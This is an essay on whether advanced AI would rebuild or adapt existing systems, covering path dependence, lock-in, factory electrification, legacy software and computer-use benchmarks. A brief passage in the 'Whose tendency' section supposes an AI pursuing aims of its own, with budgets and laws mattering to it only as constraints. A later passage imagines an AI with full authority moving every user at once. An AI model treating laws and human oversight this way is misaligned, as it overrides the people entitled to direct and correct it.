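# Would advanced AI replace existing systems or modify them, and what does path dependence imply?

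## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

If advanced artificial intelligence could redesign existing systems such as power stations, payment software, railway gauges and courts, it or the people directing it could replace those systems, adapt them, or build new ones alongside them. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Few writers ask directly which course it would take, but economists have spent decades on a related question, which is why people keep using a technology after a better one appears. They studied typewriters, cars and railways, so any conclusion about AI drawn from their work is an inference.

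### Three options and four kinds of system

A house with an old gas boiler shows the options. The owner can replace the heating by taking out the boiler and radiators and installing a heat pump with underfloor pipes. She can modify it by keeping the boiler and fitting a better burner and a programmable thermostat. Or she can build alongside it by leaving the boiler connected and putting a heat pump in the rooms she uses most. Over a few winters, the boiler then becomes a backup for hard frosts.

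Whether a change counts as replacement or modification depends on what one includes in the system. A homeowner who swaps the boiler but keeps the radiators has replaced the boiler and modified the heating system. Similarly, a prediction that AI would replace the banking system is unclear unless the forecaster specifies whether that includes the software, the payment network or the law of deposits. The boiler is easy to swap because the pipe fittings suit many makes. These fittings are an interface, the agreed boundary through which users and other systems interact with a system.

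Existing systems also differ in what keeps them in place. Physical plant, such as the boiler or a power station, wears out, so its owners eventually have to repair or replace it. Software doesn't wear out, and copying it costs almost nothing, but other programs come to rely on how it behaves, including its bugs. A technical standard is an agreement about how parts fit together. An institution, such as a court or a tax office, consists of rules and people who expect one another to follow them.

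A standard can outlast the equipment first built to it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, points out that railways still use the standard gauge, though they no longer use any of the early nineteenth-century equipment built to it. The gauge has lasted because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each new piece has to fit the old pieces that remain. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, made a related distinction between standards, whose features are fixed from the start, and other technologies, whose designs change as people use them. Engineers could improve the steam car year by year, but they can hardly modify a gauge gradually, because a gauge halfway between two others fits neither network's trains.

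### Whose tendency

To say that AI "would tend to" replace things is to make a different claim depending on who does the choosing.

If an AI pursues aims of its own, the claim is about those aims and what serves them. For example, it may depend on whether the existing electricity grid is good enough for the AI's purposes, or whether the AI places any value on leaving things as they are. Budgets and laws matter to such an AI only to the extent that they constrain it or it cares about them.

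If firms or states direct the AI, their incentives decide whether it replaces existing systems or modifies them, while the AI changes the available options and their prices. For *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed an expert on AI in recycling, who said that some customers compare the machine with the human labour it would displace and go ahead if the investment pays for itself in less than about two years. The study interviewed only two experts for each industry, so this example illustrates a decision rule but doesn't show how common it is. A buyer who follows such a rule will turn down a complete rebuild that takes ten years to pay off, however large the eventual gain.

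Competition among many AI users can produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen. Schön and colleagues argue that a company that delays deployment to study environmental harm risks losing its market position to one that doesn't. A "tendency" of this sort is a property of the market, so asking any one participant what it prefers won't reveal it.

### Path dependence, increasing returns and lock-in

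In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. More generally, path dependence means that present options or outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. Where it holds, even a complete account of today's costs, tastes and know-how doesn't explain today's arrangements without their history.

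Lock-in is strong path dependence, in which leaving the current arrangement has become very costly or unlikely. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) argued that small accidents can lock an economy into a technology. The resulting path need not be efficient, can't be predicted from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and can't easily be shifted with standard taxes or subsidies. Some writers use the term only for being stuck with something worse than an available alternative, as a reference text at FindLaw does. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) applied the idea to AI and left the quality of the path out of the definition. That usage seems safer, since a good system can also be very hard to leave.

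Most explanations of lock-in rely on increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Producers may learn to make a product better or more cheaply as they make more of it, or each user may gain from the presence of other users, as with telephones. David found two further conditions in the case of the keyboard. First, the parts of the system had to match, because a typist's skill was worth little on a machine with a different layout. Second, the investment in training was hard to reverse. Retraining a typist cost a lot, while changing the keys on a machine had become cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

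### A worked example

Suppose technology A gives each user a benefit of 10, plus 1 for every other user of A. Technology B gives each user a benefit of 7, plus 2 for every other user of B. People arrive one at a time, and each chooses the technology with the larger benefit at that moment.

The first arrival compares 10 with 7 and takes A. The second would get 11 from A, which now has one other user, and still only 7 from B, which has none. For the third the figures are 12 and 7. Nobody ever has a reason to start on B, and the gap widens with every arrival. Yet B is the better technology for any group of five or more:

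| Number of users | Each gets if all use A | Each gets if all use B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 |
| 31 | 40 | 67 |

With 31 users, each gets 40 and would get 67 if they all moved to B. But a user who moves alone has nobody to share B with and gets 7, so each user does better to stay as long as the others do.

The example resembles a payoff table in Arthur's 1989 paper but is simpler. It shows lock-in without any historical accident, since identical users end up on A in whatever order they arrive. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, note that Arthur made the same point about his own table.

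Arthur gave the users different tastes so that chance could affect which technology wins. In the version that Puffert reproduces, half of them favour A by 2 points and half favour B by 2 points, and every ten adopters add 1 point to a technology's payoff. At first the shares fluctuate with the order in which users happen to arrive. Once A is more than about twenty adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs even the preference of those who favour B, and everybody then chooses A. An early run of users who favour B would have led everybody to choose B instead. This process is a random walk with absorbing barriers, in which one technology's lead varies by chance until it reaches a size that can no longer be reversed.

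### Getting out of the trap

If the 31 identical users all move to B together, each gains 67 − 40 = 27, so a coordinated move leaves them better off as long as the switching cost is less than 27 each.

They don't all have to agree, either. Leaving switching costs aside, a group of 18 that moves together gets 7 + 2 × 17 = 41 each, slightly more than before, even if the other 13 stay where they are. Twelve would be enough to lead the rest to switch. With 12 people on B, someone still on A gets 28 but could get 31 by moving, and each move makes the next one more attractive. Until others followed, though, the first 12 would get 29 each, 11 less than they gave up, and somebody would have to cover the difference.

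Liebowitz and Margolis think somebody will often step in to get B adopted. The owner of B can subsidise early users and recover the money once more people adopt it, and since B creates more wealth than A, its owner can afford to outbid A's. They add that if people know the payoffs and how many users to expect, everyone choosing B from the start is an equilibrium (nobody gains by changing course alone). On their account, lock-in to the worse technology requires a rather odd situation in which someone knows enough to choose correctly but fails to profit from it, while the adopters know almost nothing beyond their own next payoff.

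That is a good objection to treating the trap as inevitable, but a weaker argument that foresight removes it, because everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium. A fully informed user who expects the others to choose A should choose A. David observed that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to, and Arthur held that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

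One inference from the arithmetic is that AI's effect depends on who decides. A single AI or a state that controlled all 31 positions would have no coordination problem and would only have to compare 27 with the cost of switching. Thirty-one rival firms, each with an excellent AI adviser, could all understand the table and still remain on A. AI would help these firms if it made agreements easier to strike and enforce, but better analysis alone might change nothing.

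### Three degrees of path dependence

A system can be locked in without being a mistake. In their 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice constrains later ones but does no harm. For example, a person parts his hair on the left once, on a whim, and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, and later learn that another path would have been better. The result is regrettable and costly to change, but nobody could have been expected to avoid it. In third-degree path dependence, people fail to take a better course that is both known and feasible, either at the time or later. Only this third degree implies an error that someone could have remedied.

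The 31 users of A could be in either second-degree or third-degree path dependence. It is second-degree if nobody could have known how well B would work with many users, and switching now costs 30 each. It is third-degree if switching costs 15 each, everyone knows this, and there is a workable way to organise the move that nobody uses. Liebowitz and Margolis counted the cost of organising people like any other cost, which leaves few third-degree cases. They thought such cases were rare because anyone who can see the improvement has a motive to bring it about, and they wrote that nobody had yet convincingly documented one.

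David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that the classification was of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. Puffert objects that the cases that interest historians mostly involve imperfect foresight, so the history can matter even without a remediable error, and that the classification also leaves out who wins and who loses. The disagreement is partly about words. When the gain from a new technology doesn't exceed the switching cost, *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying with the old one as an equilibrium that is still not efficient, while Liebowitz and Margolis would say that nothing better was available.

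The feasibility test is the useful part of the scheme for AI, because what is feasible can change. Suppose switching costs each user 30, and users rightly stay on A. If automated conversion and retraining then cut that cost to 20, staying on A would become a remediable error, even though neither A nor B had changed. Whether AI would lower such costs far enough, and for which systems, is an empirical question.

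### Sunk cost, switching cost and status quo bias

People keep old systems for several reasons that look alike from outside. The boiler helps to separate them, with some invented figures.

Suppose an old boiler costs its owner 900 a year in gas. A heat pump would cost her 600 a year in electricity, plus 500 a year to pay off its purchase. She should keep the boiler, because the heat pump would cost 1,100 a year in total, even though it is cheaper to run. What she once paid for the boiler is a sunk cost, money that no present choice can recover, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The heat pump's price does, because she hasn't yet spent that money. She would commit the sunk cost fallacy only if she kept the boiler because it had been expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis state the general rule that a firm will keep an inferior technology as long as running it costs less than buying and running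 the new one.

This reason lasts only as long as the equipment does. When the boiler fails, she has to buy a replacement, and if a new boiler costs 300 a year to pay off, gas will cost her 1,200 a year and the heat pump 1,100. Puffert therefore describes path dependence that rests only on durable equipment as the most trivial kind.

Switching cost is the cost of a change beyond building the new system, such as downtime, retraining and broken connections. For the house, it might mean lifting the floors and a week without heat, worth perhaps 150 a year over the life of the heat pump. That brings the heat pump to 1,250 a year, so she buys another boiler. Unlike the advantage of having already paid, switching cost can return at every renewal, so it can preserve a type of system long after each particular machine has been scrapped. In a formal model in *Disruption Costs, Learning by Doing, and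 Technology* (2015), a firm facing disruption costs sometimes keeps an old technology when a better one is available. In the cases of interest, the firm also favours technologies that pay off early over equally valuable ones that pay off late. That would count against large rebuilds even where nobody is attached to the old system.

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state merely because it is current. The owner would show it if she knew the heat pump was cheaper with every cost included but bought another boiler out of attachment to what she had. Lock-in can happen without this bias. David wrote that the people buying and using keyboards were responding reasonably to the machines and skills around them and were not "prisoners of custom."

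We can't tell which of these explanations is right just from seeing that the old boiler is still running, and AI would affect each cause differently. Cheaper construction would reduce the 500 a year for the heat pump, and faster installation and retraining would reduce the 150. Neither would change a preference for the familiar, which depends on the person or AI making the choice.

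## The case that advanced AI would rebuild

The strongest case that advanced AI would rebuild existing systems combines several arguments. Today's factories, software and offices are designed for human workers, so they may suit machine workers badly. Improving a system in small steps can lead to a design that no small change can improve, even though a new design would work better. Large gains from new technologies have come from redesigning whole systems around them. A capable planner could also move all of a system's users to a new design at once. Over a long enough future, the one-time cost of rebuilding is small compared with a lasting gain. These arguments come from separate literatures, and combining them into one argument about AI is an inference.

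### Systems shaped for human workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that production demands dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. An engineer can mount a drill on a robotic arm, so the machine doesn't need to hold it and squeeze its trigger. The same reasoning applies to lighting, heating, night-time closures and aisles wide enough to walk along.

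Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that wages also shaped production methods. He imagines a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it lasted three years, its purchase price would come to little more than a dollar an hour. A designer will buy expensive equipment to save labor that costs $30 an hour, but often won't if the labor costs only a few dollars an hour.

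But a poor fit can still be usable. Binder's estimate of very fast growth assumes that American production methods stay as they were in 2017, and he expects better-suited methods to speed up growth further. He also notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. This suggests that crude hands under good control can do a lot in a world designed for better ones.

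Sometimes only a thin layer of a system is human-shaped. Binder points out that programming agents don't type at keyboards. But they still work on code and operating systems that people wrote, so bypassing the keyboard modifies the computer's interface without replacing the software underneath. The human-shape argument gives a reason to expect some gain from redesign, but it doesn't establish how large the gain would be or how much of the system would have to be replaced.

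### When small changes stop helping

Take a factory in which one steam engine turns a long overhead shaft, and belts carry power from the shaft to the machines below. The owner could give each machine its own electric motor. She could also move the machines out of their rows under the shaft and into the order in which the work passes through them. Suppose her daily output, after running costs, would be as follows (the figures are invented):

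| | Machines in rows under the shaft | Machines in the order of the work |
|---|---|---|
| One engine and a shaft | 100 | 80 |
| One motor per machine | 95 | 125 |

If she tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements, she stays at 100. Motors alone would bring her down to 95, because she pays for them and gains little. The new order alone would bring her down to 80, because the belts would no longer reach the machines properly. Both changes together would bring her up to 125. Her present factory is a local optimum, meaning it is better than every design one small change away but worse than some design further off.

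Improving a system one part at a time gets harder as more of its parts depend on one another. A system with 20 parts that each come in two versions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible designs, and only 20 of them differ from the current one by a single part. A designer who could judge very different designs without building them would have a large advantage over someone who tinkers, and a highly capable AI might be able to do this.

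That is an argument for foresight, which doesn't always require rebuilding from scratch. An owner who knows she can reach 125 can modify her factory in two stages, installing motors this year and accepting 95 until she moves the machines next year. The trap exists only if no halfway design improves on the current one. If several short shafts, each with its own motor, would yield 108, she could go from 100 to 108 to 125 without a loss at either step. American factories found such a design.

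### How factories electrified

Electrification is the standard example of a technology whose largest gains came from redesign. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Factories in 1900 had dynamos, or electric generators, but these too had little visible effect on the productivity statistics.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories powered their machines before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and then to machines in parallel rows. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

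Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts.

During the 1890s some firms began to use group drive, dividing their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Owners could shut down one department while the others ran, and could point the shafts in any direction, so they had more freedom in laying out the building. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power was usually only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the coal saving was worth less than 1 per cent of those costs.

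Unit drive, with one motor per machine, removed the shafts altogether. Factories could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. Overhead cranes could travel anywhere in the building, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried the shafting. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from early adopters, whose results may well have been better than average.

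The change took decades. David reports that motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine puts the share at about 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. He concludes that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

The productivity gain came later still. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compare growth in American manufacturing output with growth in the capital and labour used to produce it. For some three decades output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than those inputs, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster. The surge therefore began about 36 years after the first factory motor.

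Besides electricity, David and Wright point to cheaper power from utilities and the end of mass European immigration as causes. After 1920, hourly industrial wages relative to general prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that earlier studies credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. One of them, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), also found slower American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941 than the older data David and Wright used had shown.

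Damron studied the gains from electricity using records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. When he followed the same mills over time, those that electrified raised output per worker by about 10 per cent relative to those that didn't. In a separate comparison, mills that ran wholly on electricity produced about 10 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water showed no clear gain. This pattern fits the view that the gains came from redesign, but it's only suggestive, because Damron didn't adjust the second comparison for lasting differences between mills and the records don't show whether a mill had rearranged its machines.

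Owners rarely scrapped working equipment to get gains like these. David and Wright say factory electrification spread slowly before the 1920s largely because replacing serviceable steam and water-powered plants didn't pay. Industry changed over largely by building new plants alongside old ones. In North Carolina, mills that opened after 1915 overwhelmingly started with electricity, whereas a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with a motor in 1962.

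Some owners didn't need a new building. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing floor area after it switched to motors. Even owners who built entirely new factories hired workers from existing towns, shipped goods over existing railways and held land under existing property law. Redesign was profitable on the factory floor, where the parts depended closely on one another, but that is no reason to think rebuilding the towns would have been as profitable.

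### Point solutions and system solutions

The economists Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans apply the same idea to AI in *Power and Prediction* (2022). They distinguish point solutions, which improve one task and leave the surrounding tasks alone, from system solutions, which also change the surrounding tasks so that they can use the improvement. Diana (2023) explains that a motor that merely replaced a steam engine was a point solution, and that Henry Ford reorganised production only after machines had their own motors. However, David and Wright note that Ford's Highland Park plant used both group drive and unit drive, so the shift to individual motors was incomplete.

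The book's example from education shows why a point solution can achieve little. Suppose software can predict what each pupil should study next. A school that moves pupils through the curriculum by age can act on few of those predictions, because its classes and timetables are organized by age. Agrawal and colleagues describe the parts of such a system as "glued together", and they think freeing education from the age rule is harder than building the software. On this view, even a very powerful AI may add little until somebody redesigns the school.

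An earlier formal model, in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021), also identifies where a redesign matters less. Relying on AI predictions makes an organisation's decisions vary more, which causes trouble when one decision affects another. Modularity reduces the trouble by keeping tasks independent of one another. A system with good interfaces may therefore be able to adopt AI one part at a time, and the argument for redesigning everything together applies mainly to systems without them.

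These economists were writing about AI as a tool for prediction. An AI that could also plan and carry out a redesign would strengthen the case for rebuilding, because electrification was slow partly because people had to work out what to build. According to a passage from the book that Diana quotes, it took forty years, from 1880 to 1920, to understand how to design a factory around electric power.

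It's unclear how much of that time better reasoning could have saved. Devine reports that most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, and their advice was reasonable given the costs they were counting. Separate motors often needed five to seven times the combined capacity of one motor driving the same machines as a group, because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Firms that had bought motors to save coal discovered the larger benefits when they noticed other savings. An AI able to simulate a factory accurately might have found these benefits sooner. Where nobody can simulate a system well, even a very capable designer would have to build something and see how it works.

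### Moving every user at once

If an old system stays in place only because switching requires coordination, as with the 31 users of technology A, an AI that controlled every position would remove that obstacle.

Factory owners already had this kind of control within their factories. They owned the engine, shafts and machines, so they could rearrange everything without persuading other firms to do the same. Unified control solves the coordination problem, but many owners still waited because the old equipment worked and new equipment cost money.

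Coordination mattered more outside the factory. Unit drive needed a supply of electricity and machine tools that could take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Utilities had a commercial reason to help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation work free. The offer resembles the subsidy for early users that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed, and it required no central planner.

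An AI with an excellent plan but no authority over the users would, like Detroit Edison, have to make the move attractive to people who could refuse. With full authority it could move everybody on the same day, but a fault in the new system would then affect everybody at once. A planner worried about faults might prefer to move a few users first, even if nothing forced it to.

### The long-horizon argument

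Suppose a rebuild costs 1,000 once and yields 10 a year. Over 50 years it yields 500, so it isn't worth doing. Over 10,000 years it yields 100,000, which is 100 times its cost. An AI or a state that expected to last that long could have reason to rebuild systems that a firm would leave alone.

Whether to rebuild depends on how much the chooser values distant gains. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values a gain of 10 a year for ever at 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 today, and will turn down the rebuild however long the future is. With these figures, the rebuild is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below 1 per cent.

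Even a chooser who doesn't discount the future may do better to wait. Suppose construction is getting cheaper, and the same rebuild will cost 300 in 20 years. Over a future of T years, rebuilding now yields 10T − 1,000. Waiting yields 10(T − 20) − 300, which is 10T − 500. Waiting is better by 500 because it saves 700 and gives up 200 in gains. T cancels out, so the result is the same for a century and for a million years. A long horizon makes it more likely that rebuilding is worthwhile at some date, but the best date depends on how much a delay saves and the gains it gives up.

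If AI is quickly making construction cheaper, it makes sense to wait, unless the old system wastes so much each year that the losses would exceed the savings. For example, if waiting 20 years would save 700 in construction costs and rebuilding would gain 10 a year, waiting would give up only 200. If rebuilding would gain 50 a year, waiting would give up 1,000, so it would be better to rebuild at once.

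The argument also assumes that the gain lasts. If a better design arrives after 20 years, and replacing the new system costs as much as replacing the old one would have, the first rebuild returns only 200 on a cost of 1,000. Binder expects that within a few doublings of an automated economy, new technology would transform production more radically than automation had. An early rebuild could then be out of date before it had paid for itself.

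Something similar happened during electrification. In 1909, according to Devine, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Ten years later, 57 per cent ran on electricity bought from utilities, whose large turbines had made power cheaper. Utilities found it harder to win over the early electrifiers, which didn't want to write off their working generators, than firms putting up new buildings.

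## The case that advanced AI would adapt what exists

An AI that could design a better system might still keep the existing one. Working systems contain knowledge that nobody has written down, and replacing one disrupts others that depend on it. A capable AI may also be able to achieve most of its goals with the existing system, and the people who run that system may be slow to let anyone change it. Some of these arguments were originally about human planners and programmers, so applying them to AI is an inference.

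### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy relies on local, short-lived knowledge that no central planner can collect. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. The shipper has to know which ship has room this week and who has goods to send. A planner working from annual shipping statistics would not see this, because the statistics add together voyages that differ in these details.

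Rules and structures can also reflect knowledge that everyone has since forgotten. In *The Thing* (1929), the essayist G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would let him remove it only once he could explain what it was for. This principle, now called Chesterton's fence, allows change. If the reformer learns that the fence held in cattle that a farmer sold years ago, he can take it down.

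In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described reformers who replaced existing systems without understanding how they worked. German foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Over two or three generations of spruce, yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The foresters had counted timber but ignored the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile. Scott also discussed work-to-rule strikes, in which employees follow the written regulations exactly and work slows drastically. An AI that rebuilt an office from its rule book alone might slow the work in much the same way.

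For software, the best-known version of the argument is Joel Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000). Spolsky, a programmer, describes a function that only has to display a window but has grown to two pages because of bug fixes. One fix lets the program install on a computer without Internet Explorer, and another handles a user removing a floppy disk while the program is using it. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, even if the fix was only a couple of characters long. A programmer who rewrites the program from scratch discards all of that work.

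Spolsky's main example is Netscape, which rewrote its web browser from scratch. Almost three years after releasing version 4.0, the company had only just reached a public test version of 6.0, and its market share had plummeted. Microsoft also started a rewrite of Word and abandoned it. It lost money, but it still had a product to sell because it had never stopped working on the old code. Spolsky thinks programmers can fix a bad structure by moving code around carefully, and can rewrite a slow part while keeping the rest. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, mostly agreed, and said this is why developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tend to evolve old code into new code.

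The Netscape case is weaker evidence than it looks. Microsoft was giving away its own browser with Windows at the time, so the rewrite wasn't the only reason Netscape lost users, and the rewritten code later became the basis of Firefox. The delay is also the drawback of rewriting that AI seems most likely to reduce, since a rewrite that took a week would give competitors only a week to get ahead.

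An AI might also recover much of the unwritten knowledge by reading and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a test in which the model had to work out the core logic of programs without seeing their source code. The model solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. This ability makes a rewrite less dangerous, but it may also make an AI less inclined to start one. Spolsky thought programmers want to start again because code is harder to read than to write, and an AI that reads old code easily has less reason to think it a mess.

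Reading a program shows what it does, but not always why. An AI could find the lines that deal with a missing copy of Internet Explorer, but it couldn't learn from the code alone whether any customer still has a computer without it.

Testing has limits too. Suppose some odd feature of a flood barrier matters on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An AI that watched the barrier for 1,000 days would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing the feature matter (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). It could simulate a million days instead, but it would have to know enough already to include the right kind of flood.

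Unwritten knowledge protects a system from replacement less when mistakes show up quickly. Payment software handles so many cases an hour that an AI could run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. A forester can't test a new way of managing a forest like this, because the damage may take longer than a human lifetime to appear.

### Systems that depend on one another

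A company's payroll system gets employees' hours from the time clocks, sends payments to a bank and reports to the tax office. If a new payroll system needs the hours in a different form, somebody has to change the clocks, and then perhaps the door locks that use the same records.

In a simple model of how changes spread, each change forces r further changes on average. Replacing one system then leads to 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) changes in total, as long as r is below 1. The total is two changes when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, only the number of connected systems limits the expected total. The formula is a rough guide because real systems share neighbours, but it shows how slightly more interdependence can make a modest job enormous.

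A designer can keep r low by giving the new system the old interface, so that the bank and the tax office don't have to do anything. But the new system inherits the old interface's constraints. If the bank accepts payments in one batch each night, the new payroll system has to send them that way, however fast it is. On this argument, AI would often rebuild the inside of a system and keep its interface.

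A capable AI could instead change the connected systems at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Anthropic is describing its own product, but it's plausible that AI makes such migrations much cheaper. However, a payroll manager with access to AI still has no right to rewrite the tax office's software.

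Interdependence was also a reason to rebuild factories when they were electrified, but a factory's owner controlled all its parts. When a system connects to somebody else's, its designer has reason to leave the connection as it is. An AI that controlled both systems could redesign them together, although it would still have to make sure wages were paid during the change.

### An AI that can use what people use

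Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a model that operates desktop software. OpenAI's example of high-volume work for the model is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software. A firm could also automate this job by getting its suppliers to send invoices in an agreed digital format. With the model, the firm can automate it without changing its accounting software or how its suppliers send invoices.

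More generally, a better user may gain less from a better tool. Suppose a weak AI does work worth 40 a day through screens made for people, and would do work worth 90 with software built for it. It gains 50 from the redesign. A stronger AI does work worth 90 through the old screens and 100 with the new software, so it gains only 10. If the new software costs 30 a day, it pays for the weak AI but not for the strong one. (These figures are invented.)

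Computer-use tests give some idea of how close current models are to the strong AI in this example. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI must submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal, trace the orders through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives while it works.

The benchmark reports two scores. Full completion is the percentage of tasks in which the AI passes every check, and the partial score is the average fraction of checks it passes, according to Epoch AI. Each task has about 27 checks. In the original paper, from June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing about a fifth of the tasks. Later results on *Computer Use*, a page from Snorkel AI, which worked on the benchmark, are much higher, but the page lists two different results for Claude Opus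 5 at the same settings without explaining the gap. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, warns that the tasks and grading have changed between releases.

| Model and conditions | Source | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 31.43% | 68.31% |
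| Claude Fable 5.1, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic's figures, listed by Steel.dev | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks only | OpenAI | Not given | 72.6% |

These aren't the newest models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of Astra's successor to 17 November.

The partial scores may overstate how useful the models are. In the higher result for Claude Opus 5, the tasks it failed to complete must have earned about 60 per cent of the credit on average, since (77.67 − 44.33) ÷ (100 − 44.33) ≈ 0.60. But a claim has to be complete to be reimbursed, so full completion is the better guide to whether a firm could hand the job to a model and keep its old software.

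On shorter tasks, the best models perform closer to the human level. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that take a person about 200 seconds on average. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5 per cent of them, compared with 77.3 per cent for people. The leading models beat people on Linux, but the best results on Apple's iOS and macOS were more than 25 percentage points below people's. The researchers wrote their own applications for 60 per cent of the tasks, so success with commercial software could be higher or lower.

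New software would fix only some of the reasons AI agents fail. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) found that some models clicked in the wrong places. An AI with a direct data connection to the program wouldn't have to click at all. In the longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents mostly handled the controls well but lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. A new interface wouldn't obviously fix those problems. But the agents struggled most when a task required them to recover hidden information, and a system that kept such information in one place might help them a good deal.

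A more serious problem is that the capable-user argument compares the old and new software on roughly the same amount of work. Suppose the new software let the stronger AI process thousands of invoices at once and do work worth 300 a day. The gain would then be 210, which would easily cover the cost of the redesign. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. Some of that time was presumably spent looking at screens and moving a pointer, which a direct connection would make unnecessary. So although a capable AI needs less redesign to do the work people did, it may need more to work at a scale people never attempted.

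### Organisations, regulators and safety tests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, even if the underlying methods improve quickly. Companies first have to turn the methods into useful products. Then people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. In areas where mistakes can kill, safety testing and regulation slow adoption further.

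One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the American medical records company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the illness. Developers can miss an error like this until they test a system in real use, and a hospital that has seen one will be cautious about the next tool.

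In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor added that access to a technology isn't the same as adoption. They noted that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. No regulator was blocking their use, and nobody had to buy new equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite electrification. They expect the large gains from AI to require changes in how organisations work, as the gains from electricity did in factories. Their view suggests that people will adapt existing systems first and redesign them slowly, so it is not quite an argument that AI will leave those systems in place.

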